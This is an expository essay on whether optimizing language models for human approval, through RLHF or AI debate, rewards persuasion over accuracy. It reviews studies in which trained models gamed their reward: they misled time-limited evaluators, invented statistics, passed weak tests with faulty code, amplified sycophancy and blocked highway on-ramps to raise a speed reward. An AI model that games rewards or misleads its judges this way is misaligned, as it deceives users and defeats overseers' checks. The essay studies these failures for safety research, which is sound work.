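# Does optimizing for audience approval in debates select for persuasion over accuracy?

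## What the question asks: approval, persuasion and accuracy in debate

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Readers vote on the replies and posters mark the ones that changed their minds, which creates a large public record of the arguments people approve of. Developers of language models are interested in such records because they train their models partly by rewarding the responses people prefer. A related proposal in AI safety is to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other before a judge and rewarding the winner. In both cases, it is an open question whether learning to win approval makes a system more accurate or merely more convincing.

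*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016), an early study of the forum, reproduces a thread that shows the difficulty. The poster believed that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they were not reckless. One reply gave a numbered list of problems: nobody could say where recklessness begins, drivers would struggle to judge when to pass one another, and courts and insurers could not work out who was at fault in a crash. Another asked the poster to imagine every driver choosing a speed, and described coming up at 65 miles an hour behind a car doing 40, with barely time to react. Of the two, only the second changed the poster's mind.

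Both replies are sensible, and they do not contradict each other. The winning reply ends by predicting a great many accidents, which traffic data could confirm or refute, but neither reply cites any data. The winning reply was also longer, and length is one predictor of success on the forum. The thread shows that one person found one argument convincing, but it does not establish which reply is true.

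### How ChangeMyView works

The forum opened in January 2013 and had more than 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). Its rules, which *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) reproduces from the forum's wiki, are unusually strict for a discussion site. Posters must explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters, personally hold the view, be open to changing it, and be ready to start answering replies within three hours. Those who reply, called challengers, must dispute at least one aspect of the view or ask a clarifying question, and their comments must contribute something meaningful. They may not be rude or accuse anyone of being unwilling to change their mind.

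When a reply changes someone's view, that person answers it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a leaderboard. The change can be small. *Reddit's r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (The Next Web, 2019) describes a thread in which a poster argued that hospitals should admit overweight people by force, as they do people with anorexia. A challenger pointed out that hospitals admit anorexic patients because of immediate dangers such as dehydration. The poster gave a delta but said the point addressed "a small part" of what they had been thinking.

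Moderators give rule-breakers a three-day ban, and repeat offenders risk a permanent one. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) describes the moderators as very active in deleting comments that are hostile or that fail to challenge the post, but not removing comments for their topic or content if they follow the rules. Musi and colleagues point out that the rules closely match those that argumentation theorists set for an ideal critical discussion: anyone may question a claim, and whoever makes a claim must defend it or retract it. Such rules presumably help good arguments get a hearing, but none of the nine that Musi and colleagues list requires a comment to be true or to cite a source.

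### Deltas and upvotes

A delta comes from the person whose mind changed. Any user may give one, but Tan and colleagues count only those from the original poster, and most later researchers use the same data. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) covers 5.8 million replies, of which users had marked only roughly 1% as changing someone's view. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) distinguish between posters who abandon their view, those who qualify it, and those who merely concede a good point, and a delta may mean any of the three. They add that a yes-or-no signal from one person almost certainly misses smaller shifts in belief.

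An upvote score, by contrast, is the number of positive votes on a comment minus the number of negative votes, plus one point that Reddit adds for the author. Any reader can vote, and many voters never held the view under discussion. Readers may upvote a reply because it persuaded them, because they already agreed with it, or because it made them laugh.

A comment's score also depends heavily on when it was posted. In *Is This Post Persuasive?*, Wei, Liu and Li (2016) studied threads with more than 100 comments and found that early comments scored highest, while those after the first thirty averaged less than one. In these threads, 42% of comments scored exactly one, meaning they received no net votes beyond the commenter's own point. Scores are also public, and a high score attracts more positive votes.

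Votes and deltas tend to go together. In the threads Wei and colleagues studied, 78.7% of the comments that won a delta scored above the median for their thread, compared with the roughly half expected if votes and deltas were unrelated. The remaining fifth or so changed someone's mind but scored at or below the median. Some of the overlap may come from readers voting for a comment after they see its delta. Wei and colleagues preferred votes as their measure of persuasiveness, partly because deltas are scarce (0.5% of comments in their data) and partly because a strong argument can fail to change anybody's mind.

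Audience approval is any signal that readers or judges liked an argument or found it convincing, including deltas and votes. Neither deltas nor votes involve checking whether the argument was correct. Stanford's Human Preferences Dataset turns Reddit votes into training data, and according to its documentation, the response readers preferred is "not necessarily the more factual one".

### How approval becomes a training signal

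Developers who train a language model on human preferences start with pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response people preferred. The speed-limit thread already fits this format, with one post, two replies and one winner. Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which assigns a single number to a response, and they adjust it until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. The label doesn't include the reason for the preference, so it is the same whether readers preferred a reply because it was right, vivid or long.

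The language model then writes many new responses, and the reward model scores them. Training makes the language model more likely to produce responses like those that scored well, and the cycle repeats. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, although no human reads most of the responses it rewards. A cheaper alternative is to leave the language model unchanged, have it write several responses and keep the one with the highest score. With either method, developers can optimize for the score gently or hard, and how hard they do so is called the optimization pressure. Under enough pressure, a model may find ways to raise its score without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

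Debate is meant to address a different problem, which is that a person's approval of an AI system's work means little once the work is too long or too difficult for that person to check. In a debate, two AI systems take opposing sides of a question, or one gives an answer and the other looks for faults in it. They take turns arguing, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The hope is that judging an argument about an answer is easier than finding the answer. Someone who could not have found a mistake in a long computer program might well recognise it once a debater points to the line, and pointing to it can help that debater win. If developers also train the debaters, they reward whichever one the judge chose, so the verdict plays the same role as a reader's preference does in a reward model.

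ChangeMyView only partly resembles such a debate. Direct replies to a post must challenge it or ask about it, so the person who awards the delta is usually also the one defending the other side. Other users can contradict a challenger further down the thread, but no one is assigned to. This affects how far evidence from the forum applies to AI debate, where the opponent and judge are separate.

Klenk (2024) warns in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that rewarding effective influence creates a strong incentive to move from rational persuasion to methods that work better but are harder to defend. This concern applies to both arrangements. Whether training produces that shift is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the terms are defined.

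### Persuasion, accuracy and manipulation

Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or chooses, whether or not the new belief is true. Approval is evidence of persuasion, but the two can differ widely. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) had three language models write replies to ChangeMyView posts. They showed these to crowdworkers next to human replies that had won a delta, which marks a reply that changed the poster's view. In 83% of cases the crowdworkers judged the machine's reply more likely to change the poster's view. The models were older and smaller than current ones (one was GPT-3.5-turbo), so the figure probably doesn't overstate what current models can do. But the posters never saw the machine replies, so the crowdworkers were guessing what would persuade someone else. Only the human replies were known to have persuaded the posters.

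Accuracy is agreement with a known correct answer or with checked facts. This standard is often hard to apply on ChangeMyView. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a language model to sort 2,262 posts by the kind of claim they defend. Only 28.0% made a factual claim, while 44.7% made a value judgement and 27.3% argued for or against a policy. Most posts in the last two groups have no known correct answer, although policy arguments still rely on facts. For example, the case for letting drivers choose their own speed depends partly on whether mixed speeds cause more crashes, which is a factual question. Even so, questions with known answers are a better way to study how approval affects accuracy than the forum is.

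Manipulation is the hardest of the three terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest, rational argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs as their own. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. It defines deception as the special case of deliberately causing a false belief. The researchers hold that manipulation wrongs its target even if it fails or leaves them no worse off.

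Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It questions the popular idea that manipulation must be hidden, because nagging and guilt trips are visible to their target. Klenk asks what has to stay hidden. If it is the origin of a message, then all undeclared AI text would count as manipulative, which seems far too broad. A workable definition here is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement of the reasons. This definition concerns how the influence works and leaves open whether a language model can intend anything.

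A persuasive reply can be accurate but manipulative, or inaccurate without being manipulative. Suppose mixed speeds do cause crashes, and a challenger tells the speed-limit poster that someone so obviously perceptive must already see this. If the compliment won the poster over, the reply was accurate, persuasive and manipulative. If the poster enjoyed the compliment but changed their mind after thinking about the crashes, the same words were not manipulative. Now suppose a different challenger misreads a source in good faith and quotes a wrong accident statistic, and the poster weighs it carefully and awards a delta. The poster now holds a false belief for what looked like a good reason, though the challenger didn't manipulate them.

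A reply can also contain only true statements and still mislead by what it leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that merely selecting which accurate information to present might be manipulative. In a debate, though, the judge knows that each side selects in its own favour, so one-sidedness seems much less serious there. How serious it is depends largely on whether the opponent supplies what is missing.

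### Three claims and three positions

People who worry about training on approval may be making any of three claims:

- Approval raises persuasiveness more than it raises accuracy.
- Approval lowers accuracy.
- Approval teaches manipulation.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before training, a judge accepts 50 of its answers, and 50 are correct. After training for approval, the judge accepts 70 and 55 are correct. The model has become more accurate, but acceptance has risen by more than accuracy. This is still a problem for oversight, because a supervisor who treats acceptance as a sign of correctness now overestimates the model by 15 answers. It would be a much stronger claim to say that training reduced accuracy, as it would have if only 45 answers were correct afterwards.

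We can't tell from either count how the model won the extra acceptances. It may have flattered the judge, or it may have learned a mistake that most judges share and argued for it openly. To show that the model manipulated the judge, we have to look at the methods it used. We also can't assume that manipulative methods are the ones that work. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

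There are three views on whether optimizing for approval selects for persuasion over accuracy. The first is that people approve of whatever convinces them, so a model under enough optimization pressure will learn to be convincing even when it is wrong. The second is that competition between debaters favours the truth, because an equally capable opponent can expose a false argument. The third is that approval tracks accuracy when the judge can verify the points that decide the dispute, and less so when the judge has to take them on trust.

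## The case that approval rewards whatever convinces people

Developers who train a language model against a reward model assume that a higher score means better behaviour. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this assumption to earlier uses of reinforcement learning, where engineers could define success exactly, for example as using the least energy. A reward model is based only on people's preferences, and people sometimes prefer a wrong response.

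Those who think approval selects for persuasion point out that judges can see how an argument looks but often can't see whether it is true. Some features make an argument look better regardless of its truth, and training for approval makes those features more common. A model trained hard enough should therefore drift towards whatever convinces people, even if its developers only wanted correct answers and the judges did their best.

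### Why judges approve of wrong answers

Judges who don't already know the answer have to rely on signs of quality, such as a clear and detailed explanation. These signs are often informative, since people who understand a subject can usually explain it well. But a language model can produce them whether or not its answer is correct. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became worse at recognising chatbots' errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible.

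In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident when the explanation included a phrase like "I am not sure". A reward based on readers' confidence would therefore favour long explanations and assured wording, even if the answers stayed the same.

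Experienced people also respond to superficial features. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 seasoned players teamed up with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw what two of the systems suggested and why, and then gave a final answer. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question predicted that a system was right, but the players' trust depended more on things like whether the explanation contained quotes. Even so, they rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7% of the time) or missed the chance to adopt a correct one (3.9%). The teams also did better than either the people or the AI systems alone, so judges can be swayed by superficial features and still benefit from the arguments they read.

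### How training strengthens a bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a feature of a model's responses more common. The paper studies sycophancy, defined as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed, but its theorems apply to any measurable feature of a response. Suppose a model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For each response, let U be the share of the model's possible responses that score no higher. Selection then changes the feature's average level by n times the covariance between the feature and U^(n−1).

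The covariance is positive if the feature is more common among high-scoring responses. Raising U to the power n−1 puts most of the weight on the highest scores, and more so as n grows. A similar formula holds for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Selection favours flattery and padding even if nobody asks for them, as long as responses containing them tend to score well. But if the starting model never endorses the user's mistake, selection has no such responses to amplify.

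Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters who supplied the comparisons. If those raters on average prefer responses that agree with a mistake to responses that correct it, a reward model that fits their choices will on average score agreement higher. The average is of log-odds, which gives extra weight to lopsided preferences, so a few pairs in which nearly everyone prefers the correction can outweigh many in which a slight majority prefers agreement.

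### An early experiment and its critics

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early and often-cited version of this argument and tested it on people. They describe a gap between what is correct and what looks correct to a person with limited time. The training score has the same weaknesses as such people's judgment, so a model that learns to exploit the score may mislead them too.

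Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry. Earlier work had mostly studied intended sophistry, in which researchers told a model to deceive, trained it on malicious examples or gave it a reward they expected it to exploit. Wen and colleagues tested whether misleading behaviour would appear without these steps. The distinction also matters for detection, because a method that reads a model's internal activations had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs but did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues trained.

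In the first task, Llama-2-7B, a small language model, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once against a reward model that imitated human judgements of such arguments, and once against a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. In the second task, another small model wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two simplest available tests. This was meant to resemble how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

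Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The false approval rates below cover cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
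|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitating human judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The results therefore support the claim that optimizing for approval raises persuasiveness more than accuracy, but not the claim that it lowers accuracy. Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

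The trained models' methods are relevant to the question of manipulation. In one answer about open-access journals, the model invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The model had also invented evidence before training, but less convincingly. The trained models' programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In a later experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training for user satisfaction made a model's claims correspond less closely to the truth, although its internal estimates of what was true worsened less.

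In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll criticized the experiment by Wen and colleagues after examining its code. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that, in 86–88% of cases, the model didn't have enough information to work out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

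The rerun covered only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators. It also leaves the cause uncertain. When the critics restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though it had done so in their replication of the original.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, that cutting long inputs is common in training software and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long document. This fairly describes some human supervision, but the original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented its methods as standard practice. The paper's question-answering results mainly show what happens when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, which leaves persuasion as the main way to raise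 approval.

### A small model of selection

If judges favour rhetoric, accuracy suffers only under certain conditions, which a small mathematical model can show. The model's numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates of how real judges behave.

Suppose a language model writes n answers to a question, and a judge keeps the one they approve of most. Each answer has an accuracy T and a rhetorical quality R. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average answer. The correlation between them is r. The judge's approval is

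S = aT + bR

where a and b are the weights the judge gives to accuracy and rhetoric. The correlation between approval and accuracy is then (a + br) / sd(S), where sd(S), the standard deviation of approval, is the square root of a² + b² + 2abr. The winner's approval will on average be E_max(n) standard deviations above the mean, where E_max(n) is the expected largest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives

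expected accuracy of the winner = E_max(n) × (a + br) / sd(S)

Let a = 0.3 and b = 0.954, so that rhetoric counts for just over three times as much as accuracy. With 16 answers, E_max is about 1.77. The expected changes, in standard deviations, are:

| Correlation r between accuracy and rhetoric | Change in accuracy | Change in rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.96 | +1.70 |
| 0 | +0.53 | +1.68 |
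| −0.2 | +0.20 | +1.68 |
| −0.5 | −0.37 | +1.68 |

If accuracy and rhetoric are unrelated, the winning answer is typically more accurate than about 70% of the candidates, even though the judge cares mostly about rhetoric. If r is −0.5, it is typically less accurate than about 64% of them. Rhetoric improves by about the same amount in every row, so we can infer almost nothing about the change in accuracy from a large gain in persuasiveness.

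Accuracy falls only when r is below −a/b, which is about −0.31 here. If the judge gave accuracy more weight than rhetoric, this threshold would be below −1, and no correlation could make accuracy fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a closely related result in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, named after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They show that if the goal and the measure's error are both normally distributed, selecting for the measure keeps improving the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. The example above fails this condition because rhetoric contributes about ten times as much variance to approval as accuracy does.

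In this model, more optimization pressure makes the change larger but never reverses it. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the gain grows from 0.53 to 0.97 and the loss grows from 0.37 to 0.68.

Approval therefore lowers accuracy only if being convincing conflicts with being right strongly enough to outweigh the judge's attention to the truth. Bias in the judge is not enough by itself. In the model, the conflict is strong enough when the judge picks the more accurate of two answers less than half the time.

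### Whether being convincing competes with being right

Persuasiveness and accuracy may compete to some extent, because accurate answers often need qualifications, which make readers less confident, and an invented statistic can fit an argument better than a real one. But true answers are usually easier to support with real evidence, and a model that understands a question may also explain it better.

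A direct test would collect many answers to the same question from the same model, check each for accuracy, and ask judges who don't know the results which answers they approve of. If they approve of a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, selecting for approval will tend to lower accuracy on that question. Judges can accept many wrong answers or be impressed by length and still do better than chance, so neither finding is enough to show that selecting for approval lowers accuracy.

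*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that participants who saw a model's answers without explanations or sources agreed with the wrong ones more often (78.2% of the time) than the right ones (67.2%). They were also more confident in the wrong answers. But the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, and they doubt that the result would generalise. Still, it suggests that the danger lies in questions where a mistake already seems more plausible than the truth.

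Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models give higher scores to responses that endorse a user's mistake than to responses that correct it. They took factual questions and added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

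The same reward model can therefore make a language model less accurate on some questions and more accurate on others. In this test it scored the correction higher on most prompts. Every prompt contained a user's mistake, however, so the 30–40% figure doesn't measure how often approval and accuracy conflict on ordinary questions.

### Answers that the starting model would not have written

The small model assumes a fixed supply of answers, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the model that writes them. An approach too rare to matter at first can become common if it earns a high reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this problem. In their account, a reward may correlate well with the real goal for the starting model's behaviour, but the correlation can break down once training produces behaviour that was rare or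 absent in the starting model.

One of their examples is a simulation in which a few self-driving cars help manage traffic. Higher average speeds usually go with shorter journeys, so speed seems reasonable to reward. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise it, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved faster, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps this way, so data on ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem.

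Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They trained it against a small reward model and used a larger one to stand in for the true goal. The two reward models' scores correlated fairly well on the starting model's responses. After training without the usual penalty for straying too far from the starting model, the score from the larger reward model fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the penalty, it rose slightly, to 16.81. The larger reward model also only predicts preferences, so the experiment shows that the correlation can break down but does not measure a loss of factual accuracy.

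Assuming a normal distribution can also lead us to underestimate the effect of rare answers, because it makes extreme values very unlikely. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which very large errors are more common and tend to occur where the goal is low. Pushing the measure higher then drives the goal down to its minimum. Shapira and colleagues show that a few sycophantic responses with exceptionally high scores can have a similar effect, so that mild optimization reduces sycophancy but strong optimization increases it. A judge who reliably favours accurate answers from the starting model may therefore stop favouring them later in training, and developers would have to retest the judge on the trained model's answers to find out.

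## The case that competition between debaters favours the truth

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, nobody stood to gain by pointing out that the model had invented its statistics, as an opponent in a debate would. People who think competition favours the truth therefore expect debaters who train for approval to learn to avoid false arguments.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Each system states an answer before the arguments begin, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and a debater gets credit for helping the judge only by winning.

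The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that lies will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie, and both should learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues hope this holds at every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy. They don't claim to have proved this for human judges, and they say that whether lying is harder in a particular setting is an empirical question.

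"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any earlier statement might have chosen wrongly, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

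The debaters follow a single line of objections instead of listing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali, so the judge only has to settle the last objection. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go and can't evaluate the moves but can still see who won. The comparison works only if both debaters are good. If the second debater didn't know about the expedited service, the judge would rule out Bali for a bad reason.

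In this version of the game, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Most later experiments assign one debater a wrong answer, which lets researchers measure how often the correct answer wins.

### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists treat such algorithms as efficient. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies a solution and the judge only has to check it, the judge can handle the problems in the class NP.

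A second debater extends this further. Call the judge's algorithm H, the question q, the first debater's statement x and the opponent's reply y. The first debater wins if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

The first debater needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each extra statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula that describes the debate. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. These include finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

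Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question that would take far too long to answer directly. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but a debater called Alice says seven. She must then say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. She might correctly claim four primes below 8 but claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two.

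The opponent, Bob, picks the upper half, and Alice has to split that count as well. After four splits, the dispute has narrowed to a single number, such as 15, which Alice must say is prime. The judge checks it and finds that it isn't. A range of a billion numbers would take only about thirty splits. The judge does some addition and tests one number, without counting the primes. If Alice had given the right answer at the start, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

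The theorem depends on strong assumptions about the judge. Under the theorem, we can choose a polynomial-time judge for any problem in PSPACE so that debate gives the right answer. This judge follows its algorithm without error and has no prior opinion about the answer. We can't choose how a human judge reasons, and Irving and colleagues worry that people may simply keep their existing beliefs. The prime-counting dispute also breaks into separate parts, while many real disputes require the judge to weigh several kinds of evidence together.

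The theorem also assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. If Bob couldn't work out which half of the range contained the error, Alice's false count could survive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) reduces this problem by showing that, where a suitable debate protocol exists, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. Someone still has to find such a protocol for the question being debated, and the judge has to apply it correctly.

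Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies, and they list several ways that debate could fail in practice. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. A debater that expects to lose might gamble on a misleading argument. Irving and colleagues also acknowledge that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". As one remedy, they considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty that the reward could use, and the debaters could then win together by telling consistent lies. Their proposal instead relies on each debater's incentive to expose the other.

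They also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. Two debaters that could see the whole image then argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal a pixel. With six pixels chosen this way, the right digit won on 88.9% of images, even though the researchers counted a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. If the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, so the experiment didn't test false evidence.

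### Debates about stories the judge could not read

The most commonly cited result for this view comes from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used difficult reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could read the arguments but not the story, a set-up called information asymmetry. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked each quote as verified if it matched the text exactly.

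Khan and colleagues compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge saw only the question and the two answers. In the other, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had to go on | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
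| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that read the story got 92.5% right, so debate closed well over half the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading. The 21 human judges had passed a screening phase, and each judged 47 questions in the main test. Letting them question the debaters between rounds made no difference to their accuracy.

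The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them. In one method, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. In the other, a model criticized the argument and the debater revised it. The model choosing between arguments or criticisms had neither the story nor any information about which answer was right. It therefore selected only for approval, as in the simple model of selection above, except that each debater now faced an opponent.

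Twenty versions of the debaters played in a tournament, and Khan and colleagues gave them Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts how often one player will beat another. Each debater had one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Let A be the first rating minus the second. When two copies of the same debater argue, the system predicts that the judge will choose the right answer with probability

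P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

The judge should be right about 64% of the time if A is 100 points and about 76% of the time if it is 200. Optimization that improves a debater equally on both sides leaves A unchanged, so the judge becomes no more accurate. Greater persuasiveness makes the judge more accurate only if it improves arguments for right answers more than arguments for wrong ones.

In this study, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. On a separate set of questions, judges were also more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

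The same kind of optimization had the opposite effect on consultants. As they became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because selection improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve their defence of wrong ones. Debaters and consultants were optimized with the same methods on the same task, so the contrast is good evidence that an opponent can change whether persuasiveness helps or harms accuracy.

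### Why more persuasive debaters could help the judge

A story usually contains better evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one, but a debater has to find it. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotes. A more skilled debater would make this mistake less often, and the stronger debaters did use more and longer verified quotes. A skilled debater on the wrong side can also search for quotes, but may find nothing that supports its answer well.

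Skill should also help a debater refute false claims, the mechanism Irving and colleagues had in mind, but the evidence for this is weaker. Debaters have more chances to respond to each other when there are extra rounds, yet the extra rounds didn't make the best model judge more accurate, and they made a weaker one less accurate. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the evidence debaters chose to present.

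Khan and colleagues tested this more directly by varying whether debaters could use quotes, arguments or both. Model judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, considerably less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. In this setting, free argument helped the side that was wrong. Persuasiveness improved accuracy partly because persuading the judge involved finding quotes the judge could trust, which may not be the case elsewhere.

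The models' tendency to avoid lying may also have contributed to the advantage of being right. Debaters often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, although the researchers reduced this by changing the instructions and choosing more plausible wrong answers. Training that rewards winning could remove this tendency, and with it some of the advantage. Choosing the best of a few dozen arguments also applies far less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) later combined with an opposing critic.

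### When the judge has the same information

Debate has an obvious advantage when the judge can't read the story, because the judge learns what it contains only through the debaters. In the situations that most concern supervisors, the judge may have all the relevant information but be unable to work out what follows from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* to see whether it would help there too. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

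Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy throughout. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is an easy comparison for debate to win, because their consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. They considered a judge answering the question alone a more informative comparison. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but judges that read the article did better still.

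On the text-only tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, the benefit largely disappeared. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the two moderately weaker judges, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it was the judge. A judge that can already find the answer has little to learn from a debate, and may abandon that answer after reading a good argument for a wrong one.

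Another explanation Kenton and colleagues suggest is that developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. Training judges for the task might therefore improve the results. But the experiment gives little reason to expect debate to help whenever the debaters are more capable than the judge.

The results on persuasiveness are also less favourable than those of Khan and colleagues. All five debaters that Kenton and colleagues rated were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with skill on the tasks with hidden articles, but there was no clear trend on the others. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments appeared to raise a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. This fits the claim that optimizing for approval raises persuasiveness more than accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy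 falls.

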